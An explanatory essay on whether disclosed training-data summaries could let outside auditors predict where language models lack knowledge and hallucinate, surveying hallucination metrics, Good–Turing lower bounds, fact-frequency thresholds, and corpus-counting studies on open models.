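# Would Mandatory Disclosure of Training Data Let Outsiders Find What AI Models Do Not Know?

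## What is a knowledge gap, and what would an outside audit of one have to show?

Training-data disclosure means publishing a description of the text an AI model learned from. The European Union and California now require some form of it; the EU calls its version a "public summary". Independent researchers might be able to use such a description to predict, before anyone relies on the model, which subjects it will get wrong. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how a model learns facts.

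### How a language model gets its facts

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. The provider is the company or institution that develops the model and places it on the market. It starts from a corpus, the whole body of training text, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If the finished model can name the capital of Mongolia, it is because many sentences containing both "Mongolia" and "Ulaanbaatar" shaped its parameters, not because someone entered the fact into a table. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that the training text also has no labels marking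 statements as true or false.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much data goes into training. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download. The team collected 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and selected about 6 trillion for pretraining. They then trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on a further 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. The last stage was post-training, which shapes how a model answers and influences whether it admits ignorance. For Olmo 3 it included sample replies to imitate, pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

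A provider may leave out much of the data it collected and repeat some of the rest several times in training, so an accurate description of the whole pool can still misrepresent what the model learned from.

The mixture is the share of the training text that comes from each source, language or subject. For example, a small experimental corpus in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had roughly 60 billion tokens: 40.2% from a general web collection, 11.9% from the discussion site Reddit, 8.8% from news, 8.1% from books, 6.0% from Wikipedia and the remaining quarter from four other sources. These figures divide the corpus by source, and a table by language or subject would look quite different.

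Within any of these sources, a few subjects appear constantly and a great many appear rarely. The rare subjects, known as the long tail, include minor villages, rare diseases and obscure court decisions. Models learn facts about them less reliably because training uses tokens rather than a curated list of facts, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes.

### Ignorance and false answers

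A knowledge gap is a subject on which a model cannot answer correctly from memory. Testers look for gaps with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without web search or supplied documents. When asked about a gap, the model may abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or replies that it does not know, which misleads no one. It may instead hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

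Two numbers keep ignorance and falsehood apart. Let k be the share of closed-book questions that the model can answer, and let a be the share of the remaining questions on which it abstains. Then

hallucination rate = (1 − k)(1 − a).

The first factor measures the gap, and the second how often the model fills it with an invention.

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to describe people, places and works listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sorted the replies into those that matched the subject, those that abstained and those that were wrong. A reply matched if it resembled a reference description closely enough, so it could still contain errors. Two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, matched the subject equally often and therefore have the same k, but Gemma gave nearly twice as many wrong replies.

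| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that match the subject (k) | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstentions, as a share of all questions | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Abstentions, as a share of questions the model could not answer (a) | 51% | 4% |
| False replies, as a share of all questions: (1 − k)(1 − a) | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| False replies, as a share of attempted answers | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| False replies, as a share of questions the model could not answer (1 − a) | 49% | 96% |

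The last three rows describe the same replies, and researchers have used the name "hallucination rate" for more than one of them. Robertson and colleagues' headline figure is the share of attempted answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test from the measurement firm Artificial Analysis, divide false answers by all questions that the model did not answer correctly, which is 1 − a alone. Their figures need converting before anyone compares them with the formula. Grok 4 and GPT-5, for instance, both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with published hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. As shares of all questions, that makes 39% and 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a published rate of 26%, so it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions. The model that knew least of the three misled least often. (These are 2025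 models on questions that Jackson and colleagues selected for difficulty, so the levels say little about everyday use.)

The formula treats k as a fixed property of a model, but k evidently also depends on how the model is asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts. The same models failed on 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer ordinary questions without first working through intermediate steps. These questions varied in wording and ran in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there?). Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly available. Providers are likely to favour Wikipedia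 as training text, so models probably store obscure material less well. Anyone who measures k therefore has to fix the way of asking beforehand. The value of a also depends on how the model is asked. Jackson and colleagues told every model that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, an instruction that few ordinary users would think to give.

Some wrong answers have little to do with missing knowledge. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. and was *not* associated with the All-Stars. It picked Clapton, whom the second clue rules out, perhaps because its training linked him more strongly with the label. On a question set designed to separate missing knowledge from failure to use it, the paper attributes 35% of errors to this kind of distraction and 15% to unstable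 reasoning. On TriviaQA, a trivia set, the two causes together account for under 14% of errors, while in nearly half the model had settled on a wrong fact. The labelling rules differ between the sets, so the comparison is rough. The share may be larger in medicine. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians who reviewed the remaining errors traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. Even a very detailed inventory of training text would not obviously point to such reasoning errors.

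A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. One that refused every question would score zero, and it would have placed fourth out of 36 on Jackson and colleagues' main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Robertson and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on about half of all questions, which they regard as a severe limit on usefulness. The formula also ignores consequences, so a wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong dose.

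The most important omission here is that both numbers vary from subject to subject. OpenAI observes that a small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has k = 0 and a = 0.9 in one language, and k = 0.5 and a = 0.2 in another. Its hallucination rates are then 10% and 40%. The model would know less in the first language but hallucinate more in the second, so ranking subjects by the size of the gap would be a poor guide to their ranking by hallucination rate.

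### The audit and what it must beat

An outside audit is a test of a model by people who neither work for its provider nor depend on the provider for their findings. Many outsiders already test models by asking them questions. An auditor using disclosed training data would first list subjects, estimate a hallucination rate for each from the data, and rank the subjects by that estimate. The auditor would fix the ranking before asking the model any questions, because it is easy to look at a failure afterwards and find something in the training data to explain it. The auditor would then ask closed-book questions on every subject, mark each answer as correct, false or abstaining, and compare the measured rates with the predicted order.

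Researchers are studying this kind of prediction. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), for example, models factual recall as a function of a model's size and how often a topic appears in text.

A ranking based on disclosed data must do better than one auditors could make without it, not just better than chance. Suppose an auditor picks the 20 subjects out of 200 on which they expect a model to do worst. A random list would include two of the true worst 20 on average. If a list based on the disclosed data included ten, but one based on freely available statistics included nine, disclosure would have helped the auditor find only one more. The value of disclosure is this difference, which can be measured against two baselines.

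One is prediction from public text. An auditor who has never seen the corpus can guess that little-known subjects are rare in it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject occurs in pretraining. Robertson and colleagues combine page views with the length of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links to it and several similar counts. With more effort, an auditor could search a proxy corpus, a public body of text that stands in for the secret one, such as the Olmo 3 data. Anyone can do this today without a disclosure law or the provider's cooperation.

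The other baseline is direct questioning. *HACK* (2025) lists the usual techniques, including plain queries, repeated sampling of the same question and paraphrase. The audit itself ends with questions, and if a modest pilot round finds the weak subjects, nobody needs to forecast where they are. But covering many subjects takes a lot of questions. Jackson and colleagues spread 6,000 questions over 42 topics, about 143 for each. If the true hallucination rate on a topic is 30%, a random sample of that size estimates it to within about 7.5 percentage points, which is good enough to tell a weak topic from a strong one. Covering 5,000 narrow subjects equally well would take over 700,000 questions, each with an answer that somebody has verified. Disclosure is most likely to help where there are many subjects and few verified answers, because the auditor could use it to decide where to ask a limited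 number of questions.

Looking for knowledge gaps is still worthwhile even though many products now offer web search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge of a field to search it well, if only to interpret an acronym correctly, and that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may fail to search when it should.

### Who would use one

An audit would mainly serve people who cannot easily spot a false answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) singles out healthcare and law, where rare terms come up often and people consult a model because they lack the expertise. Kim and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The survey was small and measured opinion, not injuries. A hospital with a reliable ranking of how well a model knows each subject could require staff to look up anything on the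 worst subjects, or choose a different model for those subjects.

In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Katherine Polk Failla, entered default judgment against the company Affable Avenue because its lawyer had kept filing unchecked AI-generated submissions with false legal citations. The company lost the case without a decision on its merits, and its remaining remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). The judge blamed the lawyer, who had continued despite court orders and the threat of sanctions, and an audit is unlikely to have changed that. It would more likely help court staff and more careful lawyers, who could learn which areas of law call for the most suspicion of AI output.

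Regulators would want to compare providers and learn whether the descriptions they demand are useful. Speakers of small languages perhaps have the most to gain, because commercial tests seldom cover their history, institutions and public figures. They are also the hardest group to serve. An audit needs verified answers as well as a ranking, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata, where they got their answers, under-represents non-English subjects.

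## Why would thin training data produce false answers?

A model with little training data on a topic might give no answer instead of a false one. An auditor who wants to predict hallucinations from a corpus therefore needs a reason to expect false answers. The best-developed reason comes from statistics and starts with the facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

### Facts that appear once

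Suppose a small corpus contains 20 statements of people's birthdays. Six are about Einstein, four about Marie Curie, three about Gandhi and two about Frida Kahlo. The other five are each about a different obscure person. How likely is the next birthday statement from the same source to be about someone other than these nine people?

We can estimate this by removing one of the 20 statements at random and treating it as the next one. Its subject is new to the remaining 19 only if it was one of the five single mentions, so the estimate is 5/20, or 25%. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. Dividing the five single mentions by the nine people instead of the 20 statements would wrongly give 56%. Twenty statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but with a million the error is normally below one percentage point.

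Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to false answers. Pretraining trains a model to match the text it learns from. If a quarter of the source's birthday statements concern people outside the corpus, about a quarter of the birthday statements from a model that matches the source will also concern such people. The corpus contains no evidence about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that quarter will be false.

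Their theorem turns this into a lower bound. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where s is the Good–Turing estimate, n is the number of training documents and m is miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source text. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post reporting that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

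The third term makes the bound useless for birthdays. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the term comes to 300/364, or 0.82, and wipes out any realistic value of s. Kalai and colleagues repaired this in 2025 with a version that also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

Here w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers to at least 18% of birthday questions. With a million examples, the minimum drops to about 8%. This rate is a share of all questions, like (1 − k)(1 − a) above, but it assumes that users ask about people as often as they appear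 in the training text, so an auditor who gives every subject equal weight would measure a different rate.

The 2025 proof relies on an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Any model can be used as a judge by accepting the statements it gives a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the judge's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. On birthdays that never appeared in training, the judge does no better than chance and is wrong about half the time, so nearly everything the model generates about them is false.

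Both papers also give an example of a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is close to s, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

### What the bound leaves out

It is reasonable to assume that a model is calibrated right after pretraining. If it gave its favoured statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the error. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Post-training can bring a model's rate of false answers below the bound by teaching it to abstain, although tests that reward guessing discourage this.

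Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but drop calibration. They find that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and that a larger corpus alone does not prevent this. In this theory, a model avoids falsehood only by repeating what it has seen or by abstaining.

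The other main assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the corpus helps anyone infer the missing ones. Formally, Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Birthdays fit this well, but arithmetic does not, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers. Many real subjects fall somewhere between these two. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA with specified effects. They scored the proposals against results that postdated the models' training. Training sets in which a larger share of facts appeared only once led to more correct proposals. In a field with this much structure, a high s would be an ambiguous warning, because some of the model's guesses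 about unseen facts would be right.

The theory also uses "fact" in a thin sense. Das and Srivastava note that a fact is just a statement the source could have produced, so an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact for a model trained on Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors as a separate cause of falsehood, along with questions unlike anything in the training text and models badly suited to a task. (DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which is not a shortage of data about the letter D.)

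Counting the facts that appear only once in the training data leaves out every fact that appears more often, which is perhaps its largest omission. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get these repeated facts wrong. Yet models are known for inventing books and articles, even though authors, publishers and indexes usually repeat a real reference many times. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity causes these errors. If so, counting single mentions would miss some of the best-known hallucinations.

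### A test on small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experimental test of the bound. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only half as fast as the share, which is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

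The researchers then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, hallucination was lower when a smaller share of facts appeared only once. But in one T5 run, where that share was fixed at 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40% and left accuracy about the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. An auditor who had exact counts but not the training schedule would have missed these differences.

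Miao and Kearns decided against using the bound to calculate exact rates because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so they treat it as a qualitative guide. That seems right, particularly since they measured hallucination in text that the models wrote freely, whereas auditors would ask the models questions. They found that a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

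### Which false answer the model gives

The Good–Turing argument implies that the model will guess, but not what it will guess. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) suggests that common facts crowd out rare ones of the same kind. If a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model can predict most of this text correctly by linking "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand, but it will then say that Brand B shoes are red.

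Their measurements fit this explanation. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 13% of the time but had it among its leading candidates 32% of the time. Further training on the correct facts raised accuracy to 30%, and training that also made the popular wrong answers less likely raised it to 38%.

A model that has learned the relevant facts can still give a false answer because of a competing association, as may have happened with the Eric Clapton question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found many such errors on questions about pairs of similar scientists, with overall error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. In the paper's mathematical account, the odds of a wrong answer grow with the ratio of the competing association's frequency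 in pretraining to the correct one's. An auditor would therefore want counts for the likely wrong answers as well as for the right one.

### How often a model has to see a fact

Controlled experiments suggest that a model must see a fact far more than ten times to answer reliably about it, so an auditor probably could not concentrate on facts mentioned only once. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because they had drawn every detail at random, they could measure the models' knowledge in bits. For example, choosing one university out of 300 takes about 8 bits, and choosing a birth date from a 200-year range takes about 16.

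Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Storing one person from this dataset takes roughly 50 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters has room for about four million people at the higher rate and two million at the lower. Other estimates are of the same order. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, and another that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

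An exposure is one encounter with a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large corpus may expose a model to a famous fact thousands of times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Capacity therefore seems to be a minor problem for large models when the training text contains only useful facts, as it did for the figures behind this estimate. The models stored far less when seven-eighths of the tokens were junk.

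| Training | Useful knowledge stored, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 100 exposures, no junk | 100% |
| 100 exposures, with junk | 5% |
| 100 exposures, with junk, useful text marked by a special token | 50% |
| 300 exposures, with junk | 33% |
| 600 exposures, with junk | 67% |
| 1,000 exposures, with junk | 77% |

A provider could produce an effect similar to the one in the third row by putting a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each document. In the experiment, the effect was a tenfold difference in how much the model retained. Nobody could detect the added addresses from a disclosed list of sources.

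Invented biographies are much tidier than real text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used more realistic conditions, inserting made-up facts into the natural text used to pretrain 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, much as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

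Wording matters as well as repetition. In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a model may memorise a passage and still be unable to answer questions about it if the passage always appeared in the same form. In a companion paper of the same title (2023), models that saw one version of each biography, and then learned to answer questions about some of the people, answered 9.7% of questions correctly. With five versions that differed in wording and sentence order, the figure was over 96.6%. Models that saw only one version scored over 85% when questions and answers were mixed into pretraining. A model may therefore be less able to answer questions about a fact copied word for word across a thousand websites than about one that a few dozen writers have each put in their own words.

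### Sources too small to leave a trace

A model's knowledge of a subject can rise sharply once the subject's share of the training data passes a threshold, so a model trained on half as much text about it may learn much less than half as much. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found such thresholds in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the total. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies at shares up to 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on fewer biographies, stayed near zero up to 25%.

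Longer training hardly helped. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on data that was 20% biographies, and after about 3,000 exposures to each biography, its accuracy was still close to zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments without junk data, a third as many exposures were enough.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Capacity is limited, and training favours whatever use of it most reduces the total prediction error. General patterns of web text come up constantly, so at first they are worth more per bit than any biography. A fact becomes worth storing only when its frequency f in the training text passes a threshold, which depends on the model's capacity M:

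threshold f ∝ 1/M^(α + 1)

The exponent α describes how quickly prediction of web text improves with model size. Gu and colleagues used their web-text results to predict that α + 1 would be 1.28, and they measured 1.15 in a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also found that larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families handle less popular subjects on PopQA, though the slope of this relationship differs by family.

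Applying the 25% or 30% thresholds to real corpora would be a mistake. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, which does not mean that those models know nothing in Wikipedia. Real models are generally much larger, and other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia contains. Real sources also mix easy and difficult material, which blurs the transition. Only the threshold for an individual fact should carry over.

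A description of a corpus can mislead its readers because a model sometimes learns more from fewer documents. Gu and colleagues randomly discarded 44% of their biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often within the same share of the training text. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 40%, but discarding only 38% left it near zero. An auditor who assumed that more documents meant more knowledge would have made the wrong prediction. In another experiment, they added very short summaries to a set of real Wikipedia biographies and kept the whole set at 10% of the training text. The model learned up to 20 times as many facts. Two providers could therefore both truthfully report "Wikipedia biographies, 10%" even if one's model had learned far more facts than the other's.

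### What an auditor would have to count

The Good–Turing estimate for the earlier set of 20 birthday statements is 25%. It would be zero for another 20 statements from the same encyclopedia that covered only four people, five times each. A list of sources would be the same for both sets, and so would a table of how many tokens came from each source.

To use the results above, an auditor would need to know how often each fact appears in the text the model trained on, after the provider has removed duplicates and chosen what to repeat. They would also need some measure of how much the wording varies and how often competing answers appear. Finally, they would need to know the model's size and what else it trained on, because a count that is ample for a large model can be useless for a small one.

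Even an auditor with the whole corpus would find these numbers hard to obtain. Liu and colleagues observe that simple counting doesn't work because text can state the same fact in many ways. Searching for a person's name is easier, but it also returns documents that don't state the fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that this overcounting may be why models appear to learn more slowly from natural corpora than in controlled experiments.

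## How well do counts in a known corpus predict a model's errors?

The providers of a few language models have published the entire training corpus. Researchers can count how often a fact appears in it, ask the model about the fact and compare the count with the answer. A disclosure law would give outsiders much less, so results from these open models are probably close to the best that disclosure could achieve.

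### Documents that mention both subject and answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, developed the method on which much of this research builds. They wanted to know how many documents in a corpus could have taught a model the answer to a given question. Nobody could read that much text, so they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. This number is the relevant document count. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The procedure has four steps:

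1. A program called an entity linker goes through the corpus and matches names to entries in a public database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person. For each entry, it stores a list of the documents that mention it.
2. The same program goes through the question and all its accepted answers. The entry that comes up most often among the answers becomes the answer entity.
3. Of the entries in the question, the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity becomes the subject.
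4. The relevant document count is the number of documents on both lists.

Processing 2.1 terabytes of text from five public corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 trivia questions and, for each, read one document that had been counted as relevant. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information but not enough. The researchers therefore put the method's precision at about 60%. If only documents that answer the question are included, a count of 30 means that about ten documents state the fact.

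They also discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero usually meant that the entity linker had made a mistake. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed the facts missing from the corpus, which an auditor would especially want to find. The lowest band in their charts runs from one to ten documents, so the study does not isolate facts mentioned only once, on which Kalai and colleagues base their lower bound.

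The researchers tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BigScience's multilingual BLOOM, on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each model saw four sample questions with answers, then answered the next one from memory. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

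Perhaps questions about rare facts are simply harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people had answered the Natural Questions set with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so these questions do not seem to be unusually confusing. (This was a test of reading, not memory, so it cannot show that the facts are equally easy to remember.)

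Their stronger evidence comes from retraining. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what remained. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

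This is good evidence that documents about a fact cause a model to learn it, although the second model also had 30% less training and was slightly worse overall. The evidence is strongest for common facts. The first model's accuracy on rare facts was already low, so the experiment could hardly show whether ten documents are better than two.

### Newer open models

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in recent studies still recall rare facts less well than common ones. Several of these studies improve on Kandpal and colleagues' comparison.

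In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of four different designs on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so differences between the models cannot come from the data. For each fact, they counted the sentences that contained both its subject and its answer, and they tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The models were right on 26–33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and on 79–89% of facts with more. The models differed from one another mostly on the rarer facts.

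The researchers also fitted a curve to the results, in which x is the number of times a fact appears and α describes how efficiently a particular model learns:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

The fitted α ranged from 0.084 for a small model of the GPT-2 design to 0.120 for a larger one of the Llama design. The curve predicts that these two models have a 28% and a 34% chance of correctly answering a question about a fact that appears ten times, and a 51% and a 62% chance for one that appears 1,000 times. An auditor with perfect counts would therefore still need some test results from the model to turn the counts into error rates. The curve is also too low for common facts. Even at 100,000 appearances, it predicts only a 67% chance for the small GPT-2 model, but that model answered 83% of the facts in the higher band correctly. The curve seems more useful for comparing models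 than for forecasting how often one will be wrong.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) examined the zero counts that Kandpal and colleagues had to discard. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 most promising documents, kept those that contained the answer string, and had another language model check whether the passage answered the question. This check matters because a page can mention Rihanna, for example, without revealing whom a Justin Bieber song is about. They found support in the corpus for 66% of the questions in the Natural Questions set and 71% of those in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

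A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions but only 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, it answered 11.4% of the supported questions and 1.5% of the unsupported ones. The model almost always failed when a fact was missing from the corpus, but it also failed on at least four in five of the facts that were there. The near-zero scores may partly reflect bad questions, since one of the unsupported questions asks who won "last year's" college basketball championship. Among supported questions, accuracy was more than twice as high for facts with 51 or more supporting documents as for those with 1–5. A nanochat model with 561 million parameters showed no such increase, because it could answer hardly any questions.

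A text search can miscount how often a corpus mentions something, because it cannot tell apart different uses of the same name. In one article, "Buffalo" can mean a football team in one sentence and a city in the next. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked some 400 million mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on that text. To mark the mentions, they used Wikipedia's links, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. For 66–80% of the things they looked up, searching the marked text found more correct passages than text searches did. When they extended a text search with every known alias, the share of retrieved passages that were correct fell as low as 27%.

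The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer tracked the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA better than the other statistics compared, including counts of the subject or the answer alone and Wikipedia page views, which are free to anyone. This is one of the few direct signs that access to the corpus adds something to public information. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that counts of the subject alone or of the answer alone were related to accuracy in general, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times.

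Gottesman and colleagues also tested the same model repeatedly during training. Between two tests, it sometimes forgot facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the intervening text and learned others that had appeared fewer than ten times. Among common facts, the model was more likely to know those stated with full names instead of pronouns or aliases. Neither effect would be visible from a fact's total count in the whole corpus.

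In the two Wikipedia studies, Gottesman and colleagues found that extra model size helped mainly with facts in at least 100 passages, while Christoph and colleagues found that it helped mainly with rarer facts. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because many of the facts that Christoph and colleagues classed as rare, with up to 1,023 sentences, would count as frequent in the other study. Multiple-choice questions can also detect weak knowledge that a model could not produce unaided.

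### A correlation of 0.93

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an early OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in the model's corpus that contain both the subject and the answer in that language. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability that the model recalls the fact was r = 0.93. A value of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

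A single answer is either right or wrong, so a probability of recall only makes sense for a group of facts with similar counts. The 0.93 evidently describes such groups rather than individual facts. Combining the languages may also have raised it, because facts in languages such as Greek and Korean tend to have low counts and low accuracy.

Counts in one language can badly underestimate what a model knows in it. After excluding facts written identically in another language, the researchers found that the model knew 239 facts in Korean. All but one of these appeared in fewer than 402 documents, the cut-off that best separated known from unknown Korean facts. They conclude that most such knowledge carries over from English. It was concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where guessing may also have helped. For speakers of small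 languages, the count in their own language would be a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact.

### Predicting single answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, had much less success predicting individual errors. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They broke each question into overlapping phrases of up to five tokens, counted each phrase in the corpus and averaged the counts. In their main analysis, any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer counted as a hallucination.

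They judged the counts by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher count than a randomly chosen question it answered wrongly, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. On two sets of open questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the phrase counts scored only about 0.6.

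The average log probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, a rough measure of its confidence, predicted errors better than any of the counts. On TriviaQA, a simple classifier that used only the model's probabilities sorted right from wrong answers with 77.3% accuracy, and adding the counts raised this to 78.1%. The improvement on NQ-Open was much larger, from 58.8% to 72.7%. But this result varied a lot between runs, and part of the gain came from detecting a formatting fault, in which the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer, rather than a gap in knowledge.

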